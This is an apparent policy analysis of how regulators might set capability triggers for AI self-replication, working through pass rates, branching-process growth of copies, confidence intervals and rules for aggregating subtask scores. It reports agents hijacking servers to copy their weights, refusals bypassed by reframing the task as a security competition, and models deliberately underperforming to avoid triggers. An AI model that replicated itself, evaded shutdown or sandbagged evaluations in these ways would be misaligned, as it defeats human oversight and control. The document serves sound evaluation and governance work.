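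These results depend on two strong conditions. The agent must not be able to skip a milestone or take another route, and its chance of passing a milestone must never be higher in the real world than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that testing from prepared states does not check this. The agents that took full control of a machine without completing the login milestone would have violated the first condition.

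### Using step results in a decision

Results on individual steps are most useful for showing that a model cannot do something replication requires. Every definition of replication requires installing a copy. If a model fails to do this in all of 50 well-designed attempts, its success rate at that step is below about 6%, with 95% confidence, and so is its chance of completing the whole sequence in one run. This conclusion assumes that installation would be no easier in a real run and that the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, but it does not assume that the steps are independent. Multiplying in results from other steps would produce a lower estimate with less support.

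Good results are harder to use than bad ones. Very high pass rates on a complete and realistic list of steps would make full success likely, but existing tests provide little evidence about survival. For models with middling rates, including the best ones AISI tested in 2025, the results show which steps are weak but not whether the model could replicate often, rarely or never.

Testers can improve on this by starting later steps from states that agents have reached, as Air and colleagues did with their saved machines. Multiplying the large Qwen model's success rates of 19%, 9% and 6% for successive copies gives it about a one in a thousand chance of making all three with one try at each. This estimate has a much better basis than a product of unrelated component scores, although it depends on the particular targets and on how typical the saved machines were.

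A few complete runs are still needed as a check. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B made its first copy in 33% of runs, and at that rate the chance of three successes in a row is about 4%. Yet it made all three copies in the run across four countries. It may have been lucky, or the later targets may have been easier for it. A regulator with only the 33% figure might have dismissed the full chain as unlikely, even though the model could complete it.

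## How high a pass rate should count, and over how many attempts?

A replication trigger can reasonably require a much lower pass rate than a company would want before letting an agent handle refunds. A system that fails to copy itself can often try again, and if its copies make further copies, their number may grow even at a success rate of a few per cent. The right threshold depends mainly on how many attempts a system gets before someone stops it, which nobody has measured. The test results are also uncertain because they come from small samples and depend on how hard the testers tried.

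### Possible, likely or dependable

A rule could count a model as capable if it succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k), in more than half of them, or nearly every time. The last standard could require a pass rate of 90% or a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The same model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass rate of 52%, and it completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. It would meet a 50% standard but fall far short of a reliability standard.

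Companies that use agents for work have good reason to want reliability. If an agent with a 90% pass rate handles a thousand refunds, someone has to correct about a hundred of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust, and that an agent that takes a different route each time is harder to audit.

Reliability is also easy to lose. When Ye and colleagues disrupted up to 60% of their agents' calls to outside services with errors or delays, pass@3 barely changed, but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 percentage points. The agents were about as likely as before to succeed at least once in three attempts, but less likely to succeed all three times. Slow servers and failed connections are also common in real networks, so a model trying to spread through one would probably become less reliable well before it lost the ability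 to succeed occasionally.

If the worry is that even one copy gets out, an occasional success is enough. The number of attempts should then be counted across all running instances of the model, and that total can be very large. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) note in *Ecology of AI Agents* that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. If 10,000 agents each tried once to copy themselves and one in a thousand attempts succeeded, there would be about ten successes. There is no reason to expect all the agents to try on their own, but someone who controlled that many could tell them to.

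Reliability does matter for some parts of replication. A copy that has a 90% chance of paying its rent each month has only a 28% chance of lasting a year. If a developer would notice the first failed escape and lock the model down, the model has to succeed on its first attempt, so a 5% pass rate is much less worrying than a 50% one.

The 50% standard, which Anthropic used in 2023, is harder to justify by a specific worry, because nothing changes when success becomes more likely than failure. The best argument for it is that tests are easier than reality. As calculated earlier, better defences could cut Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 81% to about 17%. A 50% threshold on an easy test could therefore correspond to a much lower one against real defences. But whoever wrote the rule would need to know how much easier the test was, and revise the threshold whenever the test changed.

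### When copies make copies

Suppose each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt produces one new copy with probability p. The expected number of new copies is

$$R = n\,p.$$

Epidemiologists use the same idea for diseases, where R is the average number of people whom one patient infects. If R is below 1, the copies eventually die out. If it is above 1, their number can grow. The pass rate at which growth becomes possible is therefore 1/n:

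| Attempts per copy | Growth is possible above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

A 50% pass rate is the point at which growth starts only if each copy gets two attempts. The largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in about 6% of attempts at the third stage of copying. With 20 attempts per copy, that gives an R of 1.2, so its numbers could grow at a pass rate far below 50%.

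An R of 1.2 doesn't guarantee growth, because the first few copies may be unlucky. The chance q that a line started by one copy dies out is the smallest solution of

$$q = (1-p+pq)^n,$$

since every attempt must either fail or produce a copy whose own line dies out. With a 6% success rate and 20 attempts, q is about 0.67. There is a 71% chance that the original makes at least one copy, but only about a one-in-three chance that the line does not die out. If ten such copies started independently, the chance that at least one line survived would be 98%.

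Crawley and Tanaka derive the condition for growth from losses instead of a fixed number of attempts. In their model, each success adds κ copies on average, and a fraction μ of the population disappears in the time that one attempt takes. The population grows if

$$p > \frac{\mu}{\kappa}.$$

If each success adds one copy and 5% of copies disappear per attempt, the critical success rate is 5%, and each copy makes 20 attempts on average. Some copies disappear after one or two attempts, so a line descended from a single copy is more likely to die out than if every copy made exactly 20. At a 6% success rate, each copy still produces an average of 1.2 new copies, but the line's chance of survival falls from about 33% to about 18%.

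Nobody knows how many attempts a real copy would get. With the replication time of 30 to 60 minutes and the ten-day detection time that Air and colleagues cite, a copy working without a break could make 240 to 480 attempts, so growth would be possible at a pass rate below half a per cent. This is close to the best case for the copy, because the calculation leaves out the chance that it runs out of suitable machines or that a failed attempt alerts someone.

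### What a failed attempt costs

Failures probably would alert people some of the time. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the copy shut down, and nothing else stops it. The expected number of new copies is then

$$R = \frac{p}{(1-p)\,d}.$$

Suppose a copy has a 10% chance of being shut down each time it fails to replicate. If a model succeeds in 6% of attempts, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is shut down, is 0.64, and the copies die out. If a model succeeds in 33% of attempts, R is about 5. Defenders who caught one failure in ten could therefore contain the weaker model but not the stronger one. A threshold is difficult to choose from test results alone because the right figure depends partly on how well other people's networks are defended.

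Failed attempts may also cost money. The largest Qwen model needs two data-centre chips, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour. If an attempt takes an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, each new copy costs roughly $80 to $130 in rent. A system that has to earn its rent might run out of money before it succeeds, while one on hijacked machines pays no rent.

Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. GPT-5.2 had an average pass rate of 23%. If it had had a 23% chance on every task, and attempts were independent, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once and almost none of them all eight times. It actually solved 40% at least once and 11% all eight times. It could do some tasks consistently and many not at all, so more attempts often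 didn't help.

Replication might work the same way. If a model can break into only 6% of machines, retrying a machine outside that 6% doesn't help. But if the model tries 20 different machines, the simple formula for R is roughly right again.

Crawley and Tanaka extend their model to copies that cooperate by sharing discoveries, so that a larger population succeeds more often. In one illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts but needs 20% to grow. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but a group of more than about 463 would grow even if the individual agents did not improve.

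Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and it does not establish that any current population is close to such a threshold. They also point out that OpenAI's published results on cyber tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Zhou and Freeman found that notes left by earlier copies helped later ones, which is some evidence that cooperation matters. A pass rate measured on one agent could therefore underestimate how often a large group would succeed.

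### What a few dozen runs can establish

Published replication tests have too few runs to fix a pass rate precisely. A common way to express the uncertainty is a Wilson interval. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in N runs, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The table applies this to the counts from Air and colleagues, which leave out refusals. The last column counts refusals as failures.

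| System | Successes | Rate | 95% interval | Rate with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 2% to 18% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 20% to 50% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 65% to 90% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 22% to 47% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first copy | 9 of 47 | 19% | 10% to 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third stage | 6 of 94 | 6% | 3% to 13% | 1% |

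The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance. The lower rates are much less certain. At the third stage, an interval of 3% to 13% means 20 attempts would produce between 0.6 and 2.6 new copies on average, so even 94 runs are too few to tell whether the population would grow or die out.

A model that fails every run in a test may also have a true success rate well above zero. GPT-5 never produced a working copy in 47 runs, but a model with a true success rate of about 6% would have a one-in-20 chance of failing all 47. Such a model would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

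The usual estimate of pass@k hides this. If a model succeeds c times in N runs, the estimate is

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain a success. With no successes it is zero for every k, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not mean the true chance is zero. A company could truthfully report an estimated pass@20 of 0% for a model that might well succeed within 20 attempts.

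The intervals also account only for variation between repeats of the same test. Each system's first-copy result in the table comes from a single target, so the intervals don't show how the system would do against a different one. Li and colleagues calculate their intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at each task together, because repeating one task gives little information about the others.

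### Counting refusals

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It and Qwen3.6-27B both have a 33% pass rate if refusals are excluded, but if refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 passes 15% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B passes 27%. Excluding refusals is better for a capability trigger, because training can remove them.

The refusals in these experiments were not very robust. Air and colleagues could often get past the Qwen models' refusals by describing the task as a security competition or a safety evaluation. The largest Qwen model refused none of its 114 runs at the second stage but 327 of 421 at the third, and Air and colleagues attribute the increase to a target's name in the prompt. A developer should not escape a duty because its model refuses when the prompt contains a particular server name.

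But leaving refusals out requires a guess about how those runs would have gone. GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from 15%, if none of its 46 refused runs would have succeeded, to 71%, if all of them would have. The 33% figure is correct only if the refused runs would have succeeded as often as the rest. Testers could avoid the guess by running a version of the model without refusal training.

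Refusals should be counted if the question is whether a model would spread without anyone removing its safeguards. With refusals included, the large Qwen model's rate at the third stage was about 1.4%. At that rate, 20 attempts would give an average of 0.3 new copies, and its line of copies would die out.

### How hard the testers tried

Test results also depend on how much computing power a model may use during a run, which testers usually limit with a token budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising as budgets grew far beyond the usual limits. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a fixed budget can understate models' abilities more and more as they improve.

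Cyber tests show a similar pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose steadily each time testers multiplied the budget and did not level off. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, concludes that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

More computing power does not always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. Extra time does little for a model that cannot do the task at all. For a replication test, it makes sense to raise the budget until the pass rate stops rising.

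The budget also affects what counts as an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one run, and in half of their main experiment they told it whether each answer was right. A pass rate measured this way is closer to pass@k than to the chance of getting the answer right the first time. This is realistic for replication, because an agent can check whether its copy responds and try the installation again if it doesn't. But succeeding in half of all attempts means something very different when each attempt can last a week rather than ten minutes, so a law would have to specify the budget as well as the percentage.

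Splitting the budget among many short attempts may be a poor way to test replication. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's actions have lasting effects on its environment. Replication is such a task, because once an agent has moved the weights, it only has to get them running.

Testing choices can affect some models much more than others. When Ye and colleagues raised the reasoning allowance from low to high, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 on general tasks rose by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4's rose by at most 3.7. A regulator therefore can't correct for weak elicitation by adding the same number of points to every score. Air and colleagues did not optimise their prompts or harnesses for the open-weight models and did no fine-tuning for replication, so the Qwen results are probably too low.

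Further training can improve a model's results more than extra attempts can. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that pass@k is not an upper limit on what a model could do after training, which can make its occasional successes more common. When Li and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for completing their business tasks, its pass rate rose from 6% to 13%. If training raised a model's replication rate from 6% to 13%, 20 attempts would produce more than two new copies on average, up from about one.

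### Models that notice the test

Some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. AISI, for example, saw some refuse to continue in its simulated environments. But Air and colleagues found in 2026 that telling Qwen models the task was a safety evaluation sometimes made them more willing to do it. A tester who does not know which effect is stronger cannot tell whether the result is too high or too low.

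Deliberate underperformance would be worse, because more runs wouldn't correct for it. If a model could replicate in 90% of runs but deliberately failed half of those it would have completed, testers would record a pass rate of about 45%, and with enough runs they would become very confident in that wrong number. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 participants, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It calls for cheap ways to detect abilities that are rare or that a model suppresses.

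This is an argument for a low threshold. The model in the example would avoid a 50% trigger by failing half the time. It would have to cut its success rate to about 3% to have an even chance of avoiding a trigger that required a single success in 20 runs. A model can fake failures, but a copy that answers requests on another machine is good evidence of ability, whatever the model was trying to do.

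### The point estimate or the upper bound

A rule could compare its threshold with the observed pass rate (the point estimate) or with the highest rate that is plausible given the data (the top of the interval). The choice matters even for well-tested models. GPT-5.4 passed 33% of its 36 runs, far below a 50% threshold, but the top of its interval is 49.7%. One more success would have raised the top to 52%.

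A point estimate ignores the amount of testing. One success in three runs and 33 in 100 both give about 33%, but the first is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%, and the second only with one from 25% to 43%. A rule that required the *lower* end of that range to pass the threshold would be worse, because a developer could avoid the duty by testing very little.

An upper bound gives developers a reason to test more, since the interval narrows as runs accumulate. The number of runs needed depends on the threshold. If a model never succeeds, five runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 50%. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 runs, and below 1% takes 299. At the chip prices above, even 299 one-hour runs would cost a few thousand dollars, which is trivial for a large developer. If each copy had to survive for a month, the burden would be serious,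 and a regulator might have to accept a less certain result.

The developer should have to fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them. Otherwise it could stop after the model happened to fail several times, or repeat the whole test and publish the best result. It would also need to add a margin for weak elicitation, since an upper bound on the pass rate covers only sampling error. Song and colleagues expect better measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins, so developers would have a reason to improve their tests as well as add more runs.

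Under an upper-bound rule, a duty can oddly depend on how much someone tested rather than on what they found. With a 5% threshold, GPT-5 would still meet the trigger after failing all 47 of its runs, while GPT-5.1 would not after failing all 85. GPT-5 would also have avoided the trigger if it had been run 12 more times and failed each time.

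## How should results on several subtasks be added up?

A pass rate and a number of runs are enough to judge a model on one task. A trigger that covers several tasks also needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the separate results into one verdict. With the same 50% threshold and the same test results, a trigger would cover from one to all ten of the models that Air and colleagues tested, depending on which of the five rules below it used.

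### Five rules, one set of results

Suppose a model has scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ on n steps, and the threshold is b.

| Rule | The model meets the trigger if |
|---|---|
| Average | $(s_1+\cdots+s_n)/n \ge b$ |
| Every step | every $s_i \ge b$ |
| Any step | at least one $s_i \ge b$ |
| Set number | at least m of the n scores are $\ge b$ |
| Weakest necessary step | the lowest score among the steps that replication requires is $\ge b$ |

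If every step on the list is necessary, the last rule gives the same result as the every-step rule. The two differ when a model can bypass some of the steps.

The next table applies the rules to the eight milestones that Air and colleagues recorded in each run, leaving out refusals.

| Model | Average of the eight | Milestones reached in at least half of runs | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 67% | 5 | 6% |
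| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 7 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 8 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 6 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 48% | 4 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 27% | 1 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 51% | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 6 | 33% |

A trigger set at a 50% average would cover eight of the ten models, though full success was still far from likely for most of them. It would also sort some models wrongly, covering GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which never produced a working copy in 132 combined runs, but not the largest Qwen model, which copied itself in nine of 47 runs.

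The every-step rule would cover only Opus 4.6. The any-step rule would cover all ten models, because each found the target application in at least 96% of its runs. A rule requiring six of the eight milestones would cover Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B. Since the milestones come roughly in order, this rule is much the same as requiring a model to get the weights onto the target in half its runs.

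These scores are cumulative, not results from eight separate tests. Each is the share of all runs that got as far as that milestone, so their average is the share of the milestones that an average run completes. Opus 4 completed 5.4 of the eight on average. The first four milestones concern access to the target, so a model that always took full control of it but reached none of the later milestones would score 50%.

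Cumulative rates also make the every-step rule stricter than it would be with separate tests. The last cumulative rate is the lowest, so a 50% threshold at every step amounts to requiring full success in half of all runs. Conditional step rates are closer to what separate tests would measure. Qwen3.6-27B's lowest conditional rate is 58%, for obtaining login details, so it would meet a 50% threshold at every step even though it completes the whole sequence only a third of the time.

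The lowest conditional rate can also fail to show progress. It was 23% for both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, at different steps, although full success rose from 6% to 16%. GPT-5 has no conditional rate for the last step because none of its runs reached it.

### Compensation and noise

An average lets a strong result on one step make up for a weak result on another. That makes sense when one skill can replace the other, but skill at breaking into servers doesn't make up for being unable to install anything on them. The 60% average that AISI published in 2025 has this problem. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI still thought models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources.

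There is still a good statistical argument for averaging. In an example protocol for testing how well models can act autonomously, METR (2024) rejects taking a model's best result or looking only at certain tasks, because both are much noisier than an average. A single task that the model had memorised could also distort them.

Noise is also a serious problem for the every-step rule. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 60% on each of eight separate tasks, and testers give it ten attempts at each. The chance that it scores at least 50% on all eight is only about 23%, so the rule would usually fail to trigger when it should. The model's average over all 80 attempts would reach 50% about 97% of the time. The any-step rule tends to trigger when it should not. With the same number of attempts, a model with a true rate of 40% on each task would have about a 97% chance of reaching 50% on at least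 one.

The every-step rule is also easier to cheat, because deliberately failing one task is enough to avoid the trigger, whether the model does this itself or its developer arranges it. If the rule instead averaged scores across eight tasks, failing one completely would lower the average by at most 12.5 percentage points.

METR's protocol averages results over repeated runs as well as over tasks. METR considers the objection that a model able to do something 10% of the time may already be dangerous. It accepts that a rise from 0% to 10% should count for more than a rise from 70% to 80%, though an average treats the two as equal. But it argues that most of its tasks are routine steps, dozens of which a system would have to chain together, and that a model succeeding at each only 10% of the time would fail to complete the chain. This argument is stronger for tasks such as managing a server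 than for a break-in, where a system may need only one success.

The set-number rule counts the tasks that a model passes, which avoids some of the noise but does not account for which tasks it failed. In the AI Security Institute's April 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, so it would have met a trigger that required 15, whichever five it had failed. A model that failed only at identity checks, which a system can sometimes avoid, would be much closer to replicating than one that failed only at setting up a copy, though both could have the same count.

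### Precursor capabilities

All of these rules would work better with a well-chosen list of steps. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest choosing "precursory capabilities", which they define as simpler "but for" skills without which a certain action is impossible. They took the idea from event-tree analysis, which engineers use to describe how accidents at nuclear power plants could unfold. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires being able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

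The skills on such a list have a causal order, and Pistillo and Stix sort them into zones by how close they are to the full capability. They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A model must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight, so the first ability belongs in an earlier zone. Pistillo and Stix wanted developers to tell government AI safety institutes about these precursor abilities as soon as internal tests revealed them, before releasing the model.

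*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) turns the reporting scheme into a set of triggers for action. Companies would replace their broad capability thresholds with a standard list of precursors, which would serve as "penultimate redlines". They would identify which precursors pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards, and commit in advance to what they would do if a model had one of these.

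Zones fix the worst defect of the any-step rule, which is that it counts skills that are necessary for a harmful act but very weak evidence that one is coming. For example, the break-in that Air and colleagues tested requires finding a web application on a network, but any competent assistant does the same for a system administrator. A rule could ignore skills in the earliest zone, require closer monitoring for those in the middle, and reserve the most burdensome safeguards for those in the last.

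The zone a skill belongs in depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. AISI is concerned about humanity losing control of powerful AI systems, so it treats self-replication as a precursor to that. Installing a working copy would be in the last zone of a rule about replication, but perhaps in a middle zone of a rule about loss of control.

The "but for" test is the harder problem, because there is often another way to do what a given skill does. Even the thief does not strictly need to pick locks, because someone might tell him the combination. The same is true of replication. Some agents in Air and colleagues' tests took full control of a machine without logging in to it first, and others downloaded public weights instead of copying them across. Pistillo and Stix cite a list of precursors from Anthropic that includes deceiving people and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But a system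 that hijacks servers may never have to deceive anyone, and one that rents servers may never need to exploit a vulnerability. Pistillo and Stix do point out that the thresholds in companies' policies are not necessarily causally linked.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a later report from Apollo Research, where Pistillo and Stix both worked, gives less reason to expect agreement on a list. It finds no consensus on which smaller abilities make up the capabilities behind loss of control, where to set thresholds for them, or how several abilities combine. Researchers even disagree about whether self-replication is strictly necessary for the broader threat of AI systems that spread and adapt by themselves.

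### A tree of "and" and "or"

The "but for" test works much better for needs than for methods. Earning money is not necessary for replication, but getting computing power somehow is. A tree can represent this. An "and" branch requires everything below it, while an "or" branch requires only one of the alternatives. In this small example, a model must do all four of the following:

- obtain computing power, by either
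  - renting it, which requires both earning money and opening an account, or
  - taking over someone else's server;
- obtain the weights, by either
  - downloading them, if they are public, or
  - stealing them;
- install a working copy;
- keep the copy running for a week.

Each "and" in the tree gets the lowest score among its branches, and each "or" gets the highest. The overall result is the score of the weakest necessary step, with each step scored by the model's best way of completing it. The following scores are invented.

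| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money | 10% | 70% |
| Open an account | 80% | 80% |
| Take over a server | 60% | 60% |
| Download public weights | 95% | 95% |
| Steal weights | 5% | 5% |
| Install a working copy | 70% | 10% |
| Keep it running for a week | 55% | 55% |

Both models average 54% and would meet a 50% trigger based on the average. Neither would meet one based on every step, because both are bad at stealing weights. The tree distinguishes between them:

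$$A:\ \min\big(\max(\min(10,80),60),\ \max(95,5),\ 70,\ 55\big)=55$$

$$B:\ \min\big(\max(\min(70,80),60),\ \max(95,5),\ 10,\ 55\big)=10$$

Model A can't earn money, but it hardly needs to because it gets its computing power by taking over servers. Model B is good at earning money but can rarely install anything. Only model A would meet a 50% threshold.

Model A's 55% is not its chance of replicating, which could be anywhere from 0% to 55% if the scores come from separate tests, by the limits described earlier. Scoring a branch by the better of its two routes can also understate the branch's success rate, because an agent that fails at one route may try the other. If model A could try both renting and hijacking, it could get computing power as often as 70% of the time.

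The tree's verdict also depends on circumstances outside the model. If model A's weights were secret, stealing them would be the only route left in that branch, and its score would fall from 55% to 5%. If someone then leaked the weights, the score would go back up, although the model had not changed. Similarly, if a user gave a model a funded cloud account, it would not need to earn money, open an account or hijack anything. Bengio and colleagues include permission to make payments and open accounts among the features of a deployment environment that affect the risk of losing control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends giving a system only the resources and permissions that its task requires, partly because this does not depend on agreement about capability thresholds.

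Restricting a model's permissions is sensible, but it is a poor reason to lower the model's capability score, because another customer may grant it more. A rule should probably assume that a model will have any resource that its developer can't reliably withhold. That includes the weights of an open-weight model, and whether it includes those of a closed model depends on how good the developer's security is.

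RepliBench comes from a tree of this kind, but the published summaries count families or average scores, which loses most of the tree's structure. Even the domain scores may understate what a model can do if they average over alternative routes.

### Weights and padded lists

An average weights every milestone equally by default, so how testers divide up the work can change the verdict. Air and colleagues record four milestones for getting into the target. If they had recorded only one, for taking full control, the average would cover five milestones instead of eight. With the same runs, Opus 4's score would fall from 67% to 47%, GPT-5's from 65% to 46% and GPT-5.1's from 61% to 42%, putting all three below a 50% threshold.

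Someone can therefore delay a trigger by adding hard tasks to the list, or make it fire earlier by adding easy ones. Suppose a model scores 80% on each of ten easy tasks and 20% on each of ten hard ones, for an average of 50%. Adding 20 more such hard tasks lowers the average to 35%. A single impossible task disables the every-step rule, and a single trivial one makes the any-step rule useless. Easy tasks also help a model reach a required number of passes. A tree is harder to pad because adding a hard alternative to an "or" branch doesn't change the result, but someone could still disable it by labelling an avoidable step as necessary.

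METR's 2024 protocol has a partial defence against padding. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, so that tasks at level i take between $4^i$ and $4^{i+1}$ minutes. It then averages the success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get a total L, and converts that into a number of hours:

$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

Because each level has a fixed total weight, adding 20 more hard tasks to a level that already has ten should not change the expected score. METR also suggests giving less weight to very similar tasks.

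But even this score can be misleading. In one of METR's illustrations, a model completes half of the tasks that take a person one to four hours, a tenth of those that take about a day, and none that take longer, and it scores 1.7 hours. Another model fails 30% of tasks that take only a few minutes but completes 20% of those that take a month, and it scores 2.8 hours. METR says testers should treat the second profile as a warning sign and assume the total is misleading.

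Weights can matter just as much when a formula combines different kinds of measurement. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* multiplies a model's replication rate by a weighted sum of two measures: how often it made more copies than its task required, and how many copies it made in total. Multiplying works well here because a model that can't replicate scores zero. The two weights, both 0.5, are a matter of judgement. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each made too many copies in one trial out of ten, but GPT-4o scored 0.55 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.10 because GPT-4o made 38 copies in total and DeepSeek-V3 made 20. With a weight of 0.9 on the first measure and 0.1 on the second, GPT-4o would score about 0.19. The formula measures inclination as well as ability, so it would not suit a trigger based only on capability.

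Lists of subtasks go out of date as models improve. All six Claude and GPT models reached each of the four access milestones in more than 90% of runs, so those milestones no longer help much in telling which model is better, though they still raise the average. A regulator could make the test more informative by removing them, but this would lower every model's score and might release some developers from a duty that already applied to them.

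METR has run into this problem with its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated even its expanded set of tasks, and at that point a few tasks can change the result a lot. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, and almost all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects the noise in a score that depends on so few tasks.

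When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve flatter, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. If a duty applied from ten hours, it could in principle stop applying to a model because the model got better at easy tasks. A legal trigger should never allow this, and none of the five simple rules does, since a higher score on one step can't lower the total under any of them.

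### Who chooses the list

Under most of the policies and laws described earlier, the developer chooses the tasks and has an interest in the result. Pistillo would instead have the tasks chosen by standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or national ones such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies and governments could then adopt the list of tasks by reference, and outsiders could compare one company's results with another's.

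Pistillo also sets out the case against this. Experts may never agree on the precursors, any list will be incomplete, and a new ISO standard usually takes about three years, which is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. Pistillo replies that experts could begin with the parts they agree on, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, could produce a first version faster. That would save time, but the companies bound by the trigger would then write the list, and they could keep the trigger from being met by adding just one very hard "necessary" step.

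Updating the list of tests is a particular risk. METR's 2024 protocol recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold should often pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions. METR acknowledges that the developer would then be under intense pressure to design tests that produce the result it wants, and calls for independent experts to examine the new tests and their results. A simple additional safeguard would be to score older models on both the old list and the new one. If a model meets the trigger on the old list but not on the new one, the difference comes from the change in the list, since the model is the same.

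This is a realistic concern even when nobody is trying to cheat. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an update from 170 to 228 tasks, with the number lasting at least eight hours rising from 14 to 31. The estimates for existing models changed, which METR attributes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. Such a change could have moved a model close to a legal threshold to the other side of it.

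## Which trigger fires too late, and which too early?

A trigger that fires only when a model completes the whole sequence in half of its attempts would probably leave too little time to prepare. A trigger based on early steps would give more warning, but it would also cover models that cannot replicate. For the Anthropic models that Air and colleagues tested, the two triggers would have fired about nine months apart. When to act depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a model that can replicate would do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the chance that a model can replicate exceeds about 5%.

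### Why full success may come too late

The case for an early trigger depends on four premises: models succeed at the whole sequence soon after they succeed at its steps, safeguards take time to put in place, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and tests tend to understate what a model can do. If all four are true, a duty that begins when a model passes an end-to-end test begins too late.

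The premise about safeguards is the least controversial. For a closed model, one important safeguard is keeping the weights from getting out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, judged that AI companies' security was far from robust against determined state-backed thieves. A company can't fix that in the week after a bad test result. Governments are slow too. The FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days after enactment just to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

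Assessment also adds delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November and covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns the automation of AI research, not replication, but a similar delay in assessing replication would use up a three-month warning entirely.

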